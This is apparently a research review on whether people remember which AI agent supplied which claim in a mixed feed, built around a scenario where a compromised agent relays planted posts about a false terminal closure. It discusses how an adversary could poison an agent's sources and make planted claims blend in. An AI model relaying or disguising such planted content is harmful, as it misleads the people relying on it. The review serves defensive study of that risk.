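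The analyst at the shipping insurer could make the same mistake after putting the false terminal closure into a memo to a client. A week later, the claim is in the analyst's own words, next to the analyst's own reasoning about alternative routes. The analyst wouldn't remember inventing the closure, but might think they found it through their own research. The experiment suggests that rewriting an AI's claim makes it easier to forget that an AI supplied it, and rewriting is a large part of an analyst's job.

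#### Confidence in the wrong answer

At the end of the test, participants estimated how many of their answers were right, and they were only mildly overconfident. Their estimates were on average 12% higher than their actual scores for ideas and 6% higher for sentences, so someone with 50 correct answers about ideas would typically have expected 56. For ideas, though, people's estimates had little to do with their scores, with a correlation of .13 that wasn't statistically significant.

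Confidence in individual answers was a worse guide to accuracy when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written it up. In those cases, average confidence was 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, but accuracy was only 38%. For work done entirely with the chatbot, average confidence was 79 and accuracy was 79%. When people had written up the chatbot's ideas, they were if anything slightly more confident when they were wrong. An employer can therefore learn very little from an analyst's confidence that they found an idea themselves.

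#### Why these people remembered more

Even so, the participants in this experiment remembered much more after a week than readers of the six websites did at the end of the session. One reason is that they had spent over an hour making the material and only had to tell the chatbot's contributions from their own. People usually remember things they produce better than things they read, and remembering that they thought of something helps them identify its source. Someone who reads the output of two AI systems has no such memory to help tell which system a claim came from.

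Another reason is that the test showed the sentences again, and 58% of participants said that tone, grammar, length or similar cues sometimes helped them decide. Zindulka and colleagues argue that these cues can't explain much of the accuracy, because people in other studies identify AI text only 50% to 55% of the time, far below the 79% to 92% in their own. But three-quarters of their participants used AI tools at least several times a week, and frequent users can be far better at recognising AI text. Some of what looks like memory for sentences may therefore be recognition of the chatbot's style.

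### Why similar sources are easy to confuse

The more alike two sources are, the more often people mix up what came from each. Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon (1991), in *Developmental changes in memory source monitoring*, showed this in two experiments with four-year-olds, six-year-olds and adults. They varied how similar the sources were in appearance or sound and in subject matter, then asked which source had provided which information. The effect was strongest in young children. According to Thierry, Spence and Memon's summary, four-year-olds made more mistakes than adults about what two similar women had said, but did as well as adults when the speakers were a man and a woman.

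The effect also appears in the answers that Simons and colleagues recorded from young adults. When participants recognised a sentence but named the wrong speaker, only one of the three other speakers was the same gender as the real one. Participants choosing at random among those three would have named that person a third of the time, but they did so in 631 of the 1,122 errors (56%).

The source monitoring framework predicts this, because people can't use features that two sources share to tell them apart. The effect therefore depends on which sources are mixed. A reader might easily tell one AI agent from a human colleague but still confuse that agent with another.

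Both kinds of similarity that Lindsay and colleagues varied matter for a mixed feed. The analyst's four agents look the same on the page but usually cover different subjects, which gives the analyst some help in remembering which agent made a claim. An adversary can remove that help by planting a claim about another agent's subject, as with the terminal closure.

### Can readers recognise AI writing?

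Whether readers can tell AI systems apart depends on what they can notice in the systems' writing. Most of the evidence comes from an easier task, in which people decide whether an AI or a human wrote a text.

People have generally done badly at telling AI-written text from human-written text. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) reviews four studies in which readers failed to do so. The texts were poems by the early model GPT-2, research abstracts, short answers to physics questions, and personal narratives by two versions of ChatGPT. Applied linguists judged the abstracts and, despite their training, couldn't reliably tell which ones an AI had written.

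In the narratives, the older ChatGPT model used a less varied vocabulary than the human writers and the newer one used a more varied vocabulary, but readers couldn't use either difference to tell AI text from human text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) lists earlier studies that found accuracy of 71% for web text by GPT-2 and between 50% and 58% for stories, news and recipes by GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3.

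Experience with AI models seems to make people much better at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written and explain each decision. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all leading models at the time. Five of the readers often used such models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article. These five had no training or feedback, and did well even when the experimenters had paraphrased AI text or altered it to seem more human. They relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features of the writing.

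However, a majority vote can make individual readers look more accurate than they are. If five people make unrelated mistakes, each needs to be right only about 93% of the time for their majority to be right on 299 of 300 articles. One such reader alone would misjudge about 21 of the 300, which would still be excellent. If the readers made the same mistakes as one another, each would have to be more than 93% accurate for the majority to do as well. But most analysts read alone, and their job isn't to check each paragraph for signs of its author.

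*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that 62% of people who read a dialogue about health correctly answered that an AI had been involved. But an AI had produced all of the dialogues, so the study could not measure how often people would wrongly say "AI" about human writing. Without that false alarm rate, we can't tell whether readers recognised AI writing or simply suspected everything online.

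The answers also varied with the content. About 70% of readers recognised AI involvement when the dialogue was scientifically accurate and 67% when it was strongly pseudoscientific, but only 49% did when it was moderately pseudoscientific. This is a problem for catching a careful adversary by style, because slightly wrong claims are more useful to an adversary than absurd ones. But one study with a few kinds of dialogue can't establish that people generally have more trouble recognising AI involvement in half-plausible falsehoods.

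The cues that experienced readers use may not last either. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* identifies typical differences between human and AI text in several languages. Explaining those differences to the model in the prompt partly or fully removed them in more than half of the cases. An adversary who knows what readers look for can write such a prompt too.

### Can readers tell one model from another?

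Recognising that an AI wrote something is of little use when everything in the feed comes from AI. The analyst could correctly label all four agents as AI and still not know which one relays planted posts. Readers need to tell one AI system from another, and there appears to be no published experiment testing whether they can. Even the experienced readers whom Russell and colleagues hired only had to choose between human and AI, although the AI articles came from several models.

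Software is very good at identifying which model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each answer. The classifier was highly accurate across many combinations of models, and did better than chance even with only the first few words. Shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced its accuracy, so much of the signal lies in which words a model uses and how often, rather than in how it builds a sentence or an argument.

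*A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) similarly finds that models differ in vocabulary even when they follow the same instruction. It looks for marker words, which appear in one model's writing more often than their overall frequency would predict. A computer can count such words across thousands of texts, but a reader seems unlikely to notice that one agent uses a common word slightly more often than another. Someone who has read the same agent every day for months might learn to sense the difference.

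General-purpose AI models can now identify authors without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models built by 11 companies. They showed five AI models one text at a time and asked who had made it, without giving a list of options. The best three named the right company at least 97% of the time when the text came from an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model.

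These models also explained their answers, and they largely agreed on each company's style. They described OpenAI's GPT models as hedging claims and pointing out gaps in the evidence, Anthropic's Claude models as treating opposing views charitably and having a dry wit, and Google's Gemini models as piling up adjectives and clichés. Some signs were as small as spaces around dashes or a mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

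A person could in principle learn to look for these signs. But an organisation that combines several agents' output into one summary will often standardise the punctuation, and may have another model rewrite the whole text in a single style. The analyst would then be reading the style of the model that rewrote it.

The same experiment shows why even perfect recognition of style wouldn't identify the source in many feeds. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, could name the company but almost never the exact model. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. If the insurer builds all four agents on one company's latest models, their styles may be indistinguishable, and one of them is dangerous because of the material it reads.

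Different companies' models can also write alike. The three best detectors each attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits Anthropic's reports that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output. They also cite several studies that find AI writing in general to be highly uniform, including one that finds a dense style common to leading models from different companies. An adversary could also use the same model as the trusted source, which would remove any difference in the model's own style.

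Software can tell many AI systems apart, but this is weak evidence of how different they seem to a reader. If the similarity effect applies to AI systems as it does to human speakers, only differences that the reader notices and stores with a claim will help them remember which system made it.

### Giving each agent its own face

Designers can add differences that AI agents' writing lacks by giving them avatars, which are small pictures that represent the agents on screen. For *Who Did What?*, Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026) designed ten avatars to suggest different skills, such as a figure with a magnifying glass for finding information or one with a light bulb for generating ideas. In a preliminary study with 91 usable responses, six of the avatars clearly conveyed one skill above all others.

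Rapp and colleagues then built a working system from the four most recognisable agents and a neutral one for anything else, such as small talk. They divided participants into four groups, each with a different display:

- A short note named the agents that had contributed to an answer.
- A longer note also explained what each agent had contributed.
- A merged avatar beside the whole answer combined the symbols of the agents involved.
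- Separate avatars stood beside each agent's part of the answer.

Each participant completed four office-style tasks with the system, then rated how well the display explained the answers, how much they trusted the system and how demanding the work had been. Among the 121 people included in the analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. A further statistical analysis favoured the conclusion that the groups were alike, but not strongly. Every group's display also identified the agents in some way, so the experiment can't show whether identifying agents is better than leaving them anonymous.

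Interviews with 20 participants suggest that separate avatars may still have some effect. People who had seen them were more likely to describe the answers as coming from different perspectives, and one said the pictures made it quicker to find the kind of answer they wanted. People with the merged avatar often thought of it as decoration. Several participants in the other groups ignored the notes, and some thought they were dealing with one agent throughout. One who had seen the detailed notes said "the tone was about the same". This is consistent with the similarity effect, although these remarks were about how the system felt and did not test memory.

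Rapp and colleagues never asked participants which agent had supplied which piece of information, either during the tasks or later. A display might help people remember sources without changing their ratings, or make the system feel clearer without improving memory. Simons and colleagues' participants also saw photographs, but they had a reason to think about the person in each one, whereas readers who treat an avatar as decoration have no such reason.

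Separate faces could even mislead people. One participant trusted the system more after seeing several avatars, reasoning that an answer is "probably true" if all the angles agree. But all of the agents ran on the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they could easily share a mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Similarly, four avatars on the analyst's summary might suggest that four separate sources had confirmed the terminal closure, when three of the agents were repeating the fourth.

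### A trusted AI beside an adversarial one

None of these experiments included both a trusted AI and an adversarial one. ChatGPT and Wikipedia were ordinary sources for quiz preparation, the chatbot helped with ideas, and the agents with avatars divided the work on a shared task. Participants had no particular reason to keep track of which AI was which, and lost nothing if they confused them. No published experiment appears to measure whether people remember which claims came from a trusted AI and which from an adversarial one.

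The result is hard to predict from existing experiments. Readers who know that one agent is hostile have a reason to pay attention to the source of every claim, and attention may be the main thing the website readers lacked. But an adversary has a reason to make its claims look and sound like everyone else's, which none of the sources in these experiments was trying to do. The closest evidence on how people remember sources they have reason to distrust comes from experiments with dishonest people and unreliable publishers, not AI.

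## Do people remember that a source was marked as untrustworthy?

The advertising study by Bell and colleagues is the closest laboratory match to a mixed feed with labelled sources. The students forgot most of the labels within minutes, and they remembered "Advertisement" no better than the name of the testing institute.

### Advertisements and test reports

In the first experiment, each of the 122 students read 80 claims about invented brands. An earlier group had found half of the claims believable, such as one that some glucose tablets had done well in a comparative test. The other half were hard to believe, such as one that only one brand of cornflakes makes breakfast irresistible. A computer randomly labeled each claim as coming from the advertisers or the testing institute, giving both sources equal numbers of believable and unbelievable claims.

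The conditions were good for remembering the labels. Each label appeared a second before its claim, with "Advertisement" on a red background and "Foundation for Brand Testing" on a blue one. The students then rated how credible the claim was given its content and source, so they had a reason to look at the label. After memorising digits for about ten minutes, they took a surprise test on the 80 claims and 80 new ones. A second experiment, with 111 students, added claims without labels.

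The table gives the probability that students remembered the source of a claim they recognised, after the multinomial model has removed guessing.

| Label during reading | Believable claims | Unbelievable claims |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: "Advertisement" | .32 | .02 |
| First experiment: testing institute | .37 | .32 |
| Second experiment: "Advertisement" | .08 | .08 |
| Second experiment: testing institute | .24 | .14 |
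| Second experiment: no label | .04 | .00 |

The students recognised most of the claims (item memory was between .74 and .83), but even in the best case they did not remember the source of almost two-thirds of these.

The evidence that people remember the trustworthy label better is weaker than the evidence that their memory for the labels is poor overall. The difference was statistically significant only for unbelievable claims in the first experiment and only for believable ones in the second. The estimate of .02 also has a standard error of .12, so the true figure could be much higher. Still, no comparison in either experiment favoured the untrustworthy label.

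The labels also lost most of their influence on what students thought of the claims. In the first experiment, students rated believable claims on a scale from −3 to +3. During reading, these claims averaged 1.37 under the institute's label and 0.66 under the advertisers' label, a gap of 0.71. At the test, the averages were 0.91 and 0.64, a gap of 0.27. In the second experiment, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.09.

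Nearly all of this change came from people believing the institute's claims less. In the "sleeper effect", which Hovland and Weiss described in 1951, a message from a discredited source instead gains influence as people forget who sent it. Ratings generally fell between reading and test, which could have hidden an increase in belief in the advertisers' claims. Taken at face value, though, the results show that forgetting the labels mainly reduced belief in the honest source's claims. The analyst at the shipping insurer might similarly come to give genuine port notices too little weight.

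### Guessing from plausibility

When students had forgotten the label, they tended to attribute doubtful claims to advertising. This could not make them more accurate here, because the labels were random and as many doubtful claims came from the institute as from advertising.

How much people believe a claim can change their guess about its source, even when the claim stays the same. Bell and colleagues describe a study by Fragale and Heath in which people read urban myths about contaminated food. The more often people had seen a myth, the more likely they were to attribute it to *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine, rather than the tabloid *National Enquirer*. Similarly, an analyst who sees a planted claim several times might attribute it to a more credible source.

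Suppose an analyst reading a mixed feed recognises a planted claim and has a .08 probability of remembering its source, as the students did for advertisements in the second experiment. If they guess "adversarial" half the time when they don't remember the source, they will call the claim adversarial .08 + .92 × .50 = 54% of the time. If the claim is plausible enough to lower that guessing rate to .30, they will call it adversarial 36% of the time.

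Now suppose the port authority agent makes a true but startling report. The analyst has a .14 probability of remembering its source, and otherwise guesses "adversarial" 70% of the time because the report sounds odd. The analyst would then call it adversarial .86 × .70 = 60% of the time, far more often than the plausible planted claim. The guessing rates are invented, and the students in the second experiment could also answer that a claim had no label. But with source memory this weak, the analyst's judgment of the source depends almost entirely on how a claim sounds, and the adversary can choose how its own claims sound.

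Bell and colleagues similarly conclude that advertisers may gain little by evading the labelling rules. People find a moderate claim more credible when they read it, and they are less likely to trace it back to advertising once they have forgotten the label.

### Does the mind tag only what is false?

An influential theory predicts that people should remember untrustworthy sources particularly well. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues developed it in the early 1990s from Spinoza's idea that understanding a statement means accepting it. On this "Spinozan" view, people store everything they read as true and mentally tag only what they then find to be false. On the rival view, named after Descartes, people can store a statement without judging it and later tag it as true or false.

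If only falsehoods need a tag, a reader interrupted before tagging a false statement will go on believing it. Gilbert's experiments seemed to show this. People read made-up translations such as "a monishna is a star", two-thirds of which came with a verdict of true or false. Distracting them while they took in the verdict made them worse at identifying false statements later, but not true ones.

These experiments counted correct answers without separating memory from guessing. Suppose that distraction halves memory for both verdicts, from .60 to .30, and that people who have forgotten a verdict guess "true" 80% of the time. Correct answers about true statements fall only from 92% to 86%, because correct guesses make up for most of the lost memory. Correct answers about false statements fall from 68% to 44%. Someone looking only at the raw scores would think that distraction mainly harms memory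 for "false" verdicts, although it has harmed memory for both equally.

The theory also has trouble with some kinds of statements. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?* explains that people quickly reject "soft soap is edible", even when distracted, because they already know it isn't, and that when they learn "Amy is liberal" is false, they remember that Amy is conservative instead of storing the original statement with a "false" tag.

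Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder tested the Spinozan view with a model that corrects for guessing. In their 2013 study, people read statements from Hans, who always told the truth, Paul, who always lied, and Fritz, who told the truth half the time. People remembered Hans and Paul about equally well, and both better than Fritz. In 2019 the two researchers repeated Gilbert's distraction test. For trivia statements, distraction harmed memory for both "true" and "false" verdicts. For the made-up translations, it harmed only memory for "true" verdicts, which is the opposite of what the Spinozan view predicts.

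Nadarevic and Erdfelder concluded that people attach whichever tags are most useful in the situation. Hans and Paul are both informative because people who know that either one made a statement can tell whether it is true, which they can't do with Fritz. The same reasoning could explain why Bell and colleagues' students tended to remember the institute better. They rated unlabelled claims about as low as advertisements, so they seem to have been sceptical by default. The label "Advertisement" then added little to what they already assumed, while the institute's label gave them a reason to change their minds.

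This is a problem for the analyst, because a compromised agent is more like Fritz than Paul. Most of what the forum agent passes on comes from ordinary people talking about ports, and only a few posts are planted. An agent that lied every time would be easier to remember and deal with. An adversary who wants readers to forget the source of a lie could therefore surround it with true and useful reports.

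### Verdicts on individual claims

A later experiment found much better memory for warnings. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 people 60 advertising claims, 48 of which a consumer institute had supposedly checked. A green thumbs-up badge marked a claim as true, a red thumbs-down badge marked it as false, and the 12 unchecked claims had no badge. For one group, 36 claims were marked true and 12 false, and for the other, the numbers were reversed.

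After correction for guessing, people remembered between 57% and 66% of the badges on claims they recognised. Both groups remembered "true" badges as well as "false" ones, within the margin of error. This counts against the Spinozan view and against the idea that people mainly tag whatever is unexpected, which would have favoured the rarer badge. It also fits poorly with a simple version of the usefulness account, since a "true" badge among many "false" ones should be especially worth remembering. Nadarevic and Bell favour the Cartesian view but add that tagging may be optional.

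The mix of badges did change how people guessed when they had forgotten a claim's badge. Those who had seen mostly "true" badges guessed "true" about 70% of the time, compared with about 27% for those who had seen mostly "false" badges. People also recognised a claim more often if its badge was the rarer kind, but this didn't help them remember which badge it had.

People remembered around 60% of the badges here, but only 8% of the advertisement labels in Bell and colleagues' second experiment. One likely reason is that Nadarevic and Bell told people to memorise what they saw. They also used fewer claims, and only a short questionnaire separated reading from the test. Another possible reason is that a badge gives a verdict on the claim itself, whereas "Advertisement" names a source and readers have to work out what that implies about the claim. A verdict may be easier to remember because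 it changes what the reader has learned about the product. No experiment here separates these explanations.

Better memory would make a plausible lie less of a problem. If the analyst remembered the source of 60% of recognised claims, lowering the guessing rate from .50 to .30 would reduce correct "adversarial" answers from 80% to 72%, whereas in the earlier illustration they fell from 54% to 36%. However, somebody must supply the verdicts. An employer who learns that the forum agent is compromised can warn the analyst about the agent, but usually can't say which of its reports are false.

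### Cheaters and surprises

We would expect people to remember someone who has cheated them better than other untrustworthy sources. Some evolutionary psychologists argue that cooperation could only have evolved among people who kept track of cheats, and that the mind therefore has a specialised mechanism for detecting and remembering them. Early experiments gave this some support.

Later work suggests that people remember surprises, whether good or bad. Süssenbach and colleagues note in their review that people remember cheaters well where cooperation is the norm, and remember cooperators particularly well in games where most players cheat.

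In an experiment by Mieth, Schaper and colleagues (2020), reported in *Memory and metamemory for social interactions*, each participant invested 15 or 30 cents of real money with each of 40 partners, whom they saw only as photographs. Half of the partners looked trustworthy and half didn't, according to earlier ratings, and the experimenters decided at random who would cheat. A partner who cooperated earned the participant 5 or 10 cents, and one who cheated lost them the same amount.

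Among the 93 people who simply played the game, source memory was better when a partner's behaviour didn't fit their face, as when a trustworthy-looking partner cheated or an untrustworthy-looking one cooperated. A model in which memory depended only on this mismatch, with no extra advantage for cheating, fitted the answers well. When people had forgotten what a partner did, they guessed from the face, choosing "cheated" for 71% of the untrustworthy-looking partners and 38% of the trustworthy-looking ones.

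An honest appearance therefore makes a betrayal easier to remember, but it also protects the cheat if the victim has forgotten. The players learned about each betrayal within seconds, from a loss on the screen, whereas a planted claim that fits the port authority's usual style causes no surprise until somebody discovers that it is false. By then, the analyst may have forgotten where it came from.

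Being suspicious doesn't necessarily help people remember bad behaviour. Süssenbach and colleagues showed 104 students photographs of men with labels such as "scientist" or "trickster", then described something honest or dishonest each man had done. Students with a strong fear of being exploited were better than others at remembering tricksters who behaved well, but not at remembering tricksters who behaved badly. They expected tricksters to behave badly, so only good behaviour surprised them. An analyst who distrusts the forum agent might similarly remember best the times it turned out to be right.

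Bell and colleagues' results fit this pattern only in part. People expect unbelievable claims from advertisers, and in the first experiment students almost never remembered the source of these claims (.02). They remembered it much more often when the advertiser's claim was believable (.32). But in the second experiment, source memory was .08 for both kinds of claim. For the institute, source memory was if anything better for believable claims, which people would expect from it. Surprise seems to improve source memory more reliably for faces and household objects than for labels on a long list of claims.

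### Opinions and facts

The kind of claim also affects whether people remember its source. *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts* (Mirny and Spiller, 2025) reports 13 experiments with a total of 7,510 people. Participants typically saw six or eight people, each with a name, a photograph, two factual statements and two opinions. After answering questions about themselves, participants matched claims to faces, half of which were new to them.

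In the first experiment, participants chose the right person for 47% of opinions and 34% of facts. The gap was smaller, usually three to five percentage points, in later experiments with apartment reviews, book reviews and advice about an invented disease. Calling some of the advisers doctors didn't significantly change the gap. Three of the 13 experiments found no advantage for opinions, including one in which the sources were media outlets.

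Mirny and Spiller argue that people remember who holds an opinion because an opinion like "Sunrises are prettier than sunsets" tells them something about the person, while a fact like "Canberra is the capital of Australia" tells them almost nothing. To test this, they added facts about the speaker, such as playing tennis every Monday. Participants matched 42% of these to the right person, about the same as for opinions (41%) and more than for facts about the world (38%).

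Another experiment made opinions less revealing about the people who presented them. Some participants were told that the people in the photographs had written the book reviews beside them, and others that these people were only passing on someone else's reviews, drawn at random from a hat. Participants' accuracy in remembering who had presented a claim was 37% for opinions and 34% for facts when the people shown were the writers, and 28% and 27% when they were passing reviews on. The advantage of opinions shrank, though not by a statistically significant amount. Overall accuracy for both kinds of claim fell by more.

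An AI agent that summarises other people's posts expresses no views of its own, like someone passing on reviews drawn from a hat. The analyst's summary consists mostly of facts about ports and ships relayed by such agents, so a typical item, such as the terminal closure, gives very little indication of which agent supplied it. Asking agents to express opinions would be a poor remedy, because the gain is a few percentage points at most in most of these experiments, and an adversarial source could still report only facts.

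### Predicting one's own source memory

People could note where a claim came from if they knew they were likely to forget it, but they often misjudge which sources they will remember. In Mieth and colleagues' experiment, a second group of 92 players predicted after each round how likely they were to remember the partner's behaviour. They expected to remember it better when it fitted the partner's face, but the other group remembered it better when it didn't. So the misjudgement that Schaper and colleagues found with frying pans and shampoo also occurs when people's own money is at stake.

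Mieth and colleagues suggest that this happens because a cheat who looks like a cheat is easy to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign that they will remember. An unexpected cheat takes more thought, which helps people remember. An analyst who reads a wild rumour from the forums might likewise feel sure of remembering its source, because forums often produce rumours.

People also believe that cheats are memorable. After the memory test, players thought they had remembered cheating better than cooperation, and 100 students who had only read a description of the game predicted that other people would remember cheating better. Mieth and colleagues point out that someone with this belief may make little effort to memorise who cheated. For the same reason, an analyst who has just heard that an agent is hostile might see no need to write it down.

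Players who made predictions recognised more faces, and they no longer remembered surprising behaviour significantly better than expected behaviour. Mieth and colleagues think the prediction question drew attention to whether a partner's behaviour fitted the face, which strengthened memory for behaviour that did. Asking readers to think about the source of each claim might therefore help them remember unsurprising sources, although the players who made predictions also spent longer on each partner.

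Correcting the misjudgement did not seem to improve memory. In Schaper and colleagues' experiment, some people tried to recall each room before predicting how well they would remember it. They no longer predicted better memory for expected rooms, and they chose equal numbers of expected and unexpected pairs to study again. But their memory for expected rooms was no better than that of people who had predicted straight away (.31 compared with .48, both very uncertain). Their memory for unexpected rooms was clearly worse (.64 compared with .83), perhaps because they had restudied fewer of those pairs.

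Trying to recall each object's room did give people some sense of which ones they remembered. They named the right room 68% of the time, predicted better memory for the objects they had got right, and more often chose to restudy the ones they had got wrong. An analyst could test their own memory in the same way by trying to name the agent behind each claim before looking at the label again. In Schaper and colleagues' experiment, people saw each restudied pair for only four seconds, which may have been too short to strengthen a memory they had correctly judged to be weak.

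## Does knowing that a source is bad stop people believing it?

Suppose the shipping insurer discovers the planted posts and tells its analyst that the forum agent is compromised. The analyst might still believe that the terminal will close. She could remember the claim after forgetting the warning (the sleeper effect), or the claim could feel true because she saw it several times (the illusory truth effect). She could also remember where the claim came from and still rely on it in her reasoning (the continued influence effect).

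Better memory for sources would help most with the sleeper effect. It would do little about continued influence, where the person already knows the source is bad.

### The sleeper effect

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Each article ended with the name of an author or publication. In each booklet, two of the names were sources that students generally trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and two were sources they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The same article carried a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted one in others.

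The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards, and again four weeks later. Among the 61 who attended all three sessions, trusted sources were much more persuasive at first. Opinions moved towards the article in 23% of cases when the source was trusted and 7% when it was not, after subtracting the cases where they moved away. Four weeks later, the figures were about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for the others.

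After four weeks, between 55% and 77% of students, depending on the group, could still name an article's source when asked, so forgetting doesn't fully explain this. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people can come to accept a bad source's message without forgetting the source, as long as the message comes to mind without it. A student thinking about submarines, for example, may recall the argument without thinking of *Pravda*. Forgetting may still have played a part, since students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source were the worst at recalling it, and they were the ones who could still come to agree with it.

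Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and in the 1970s some reviewers advised giving up on it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available studies and found that the effect does occur, under fairly narrow conditions. The arguments and the reason for doubting them must both make a strong impression at the start. The effect is also stronger when people are able and motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt comes after the message. One explanation is that both impressions fade, but the first fades more slowly.

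Bell and colleagues may have seen no rise in belief in advertisers' claims because their labels appeared a second before each claim. An employer who discovers a compromised agent is worse off because the warning comes after the claim. The analyst had already read the closure claim, thought hard about alternative routes and found the claim sensible before hearing about the planted posts. These are close to the conditions in which a sleeper effect is most likely.

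Warnings on news stories can wear off too. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) reports that fake-news warnings helped briefly before partisan bias returned, and suggests the sleeper effect as a reason.

### The illusory truth effect

People rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, even though repetition adds no evidence. This could happen because they remember a claim but forget where they read it, and assume it came from a more reliable source. Or they may find a repeated statement easier to take in and mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

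*The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) points out that these explanations predict opposite changes over time. If people believe repeated statements because they have forgotten the source, the effect of repetition should grow. If ease is the cause, the effect should shrink. The study tested people at delays of up to a month, and the effect shrank but didn't disappear, so better source memory would probably remove only part of the effect.

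Researchers know less about repeated claims that were marked false when people first saw them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) sorted 360 estimates of the effect by whether the statements had been marked this way, and only 40 came from statements that had. Repetition also doesn't always increase belief. In an experiment that PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes, seeing fabricated videos of politicians more than once did not make the wild claims in them more believable.

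It is plausible that a terminal would close for repairs, and an AI summary can easily repeat the claim. If the forum agent reports the closure on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the analyst then puts it in a memo, the analyst has encountered the claim three times, all because of one planted post.

### Relying on a video known to be fake

The clearest recent evidence of continued influence comes from deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made new ones so that participants could not have seen them before. In one, a fictional local official admits in a bar that he took a bribe, and in another, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Participants watched a video, said whether the person was guilty, and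 explained their answer.

The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the fake video as a reason, in the two experiments that varied the warning.

| Warning before the video | Official | Influencer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 62.5% | – |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 56.0% |

When background noise drowned out the official's confession, only 10.4% judged him guilty based on the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence.

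Some people may have doubted the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who had been warned and agreed that the video was fake. Across three experiments, between 45% and 54% of them still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

The experiments may overstate the problem. The official was fictional, so some participants may have treated the fake video like a film, where viewers routinely judge characters by what they see on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out. Their groups were also small, with 34 to 75 people watching each version of the deepfake.

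Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read several statements about a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, and was therefore probably false, lowered ratings of the politician's guilt. But people who read the warning still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video did.

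In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her reduced belief in the accusation but did not make the warning work better. Discrediting her and giving the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with a respected witness and no warning.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues suggest that a correction can leave a gap in people's understanding of events. Once the politician is ruled out, people no longer know who drove the car. They dislike the gap and fill it with whatever information they have. The analyst might have noticed that fewer ships were heading for the terminal and blamed the reported closure. If that report turns out to be false, the analyst needs another explanation for the missing ships, and without one may drift back to believing in the closure.

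The feelings a false claim creates can also outlast belief in it. In the experiment PsyPost describes, fact-checks made people less likely to think the footage was real but did not improve their opinion of the politicians. Those negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week anyway.

### Labels and warnings about AI

An "AI-generated" label identifies the source of a text but not whether the text is false. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. One group saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, another saw a label naming a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

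The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, yet they changed their minds about as much as everyone else. Their support rose 0.1 points more than that of people who saw no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point less than that of people who thought a human expert had written the message (interval −2.9 to 0.8).

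Readers in this experiment had little reason to discount the messages, because the label called the AI an expert and the researchers had corrected factual errors. The result therefore doesn't show that people fail to discount a bad source. Other experiments have found some penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people thought less of the AI's competence but were just as willing to use its advice.

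#### Discrediting AI in general

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) gave people a much better reason for doubt. Most of the 1,223 American participants in its two experiments read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics (the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone). The second version of the article cited invented experts and statistics. Participants then rated statements about the economy, to measure how far they relied on the article, and said how much they trusted AI-generated information.

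Before the article, some people read a passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and make things up. In the second experiment, the passage also explained that malicious people can use AI to produce misleading arguments. Afterwards, others read a short debunking that listed common criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found the article's arguments misleading. One group read both.

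The published test statistics give a rough idea of how much of the article's influence each measure removed, if the groups were of equal size:

| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes | 10% | – |
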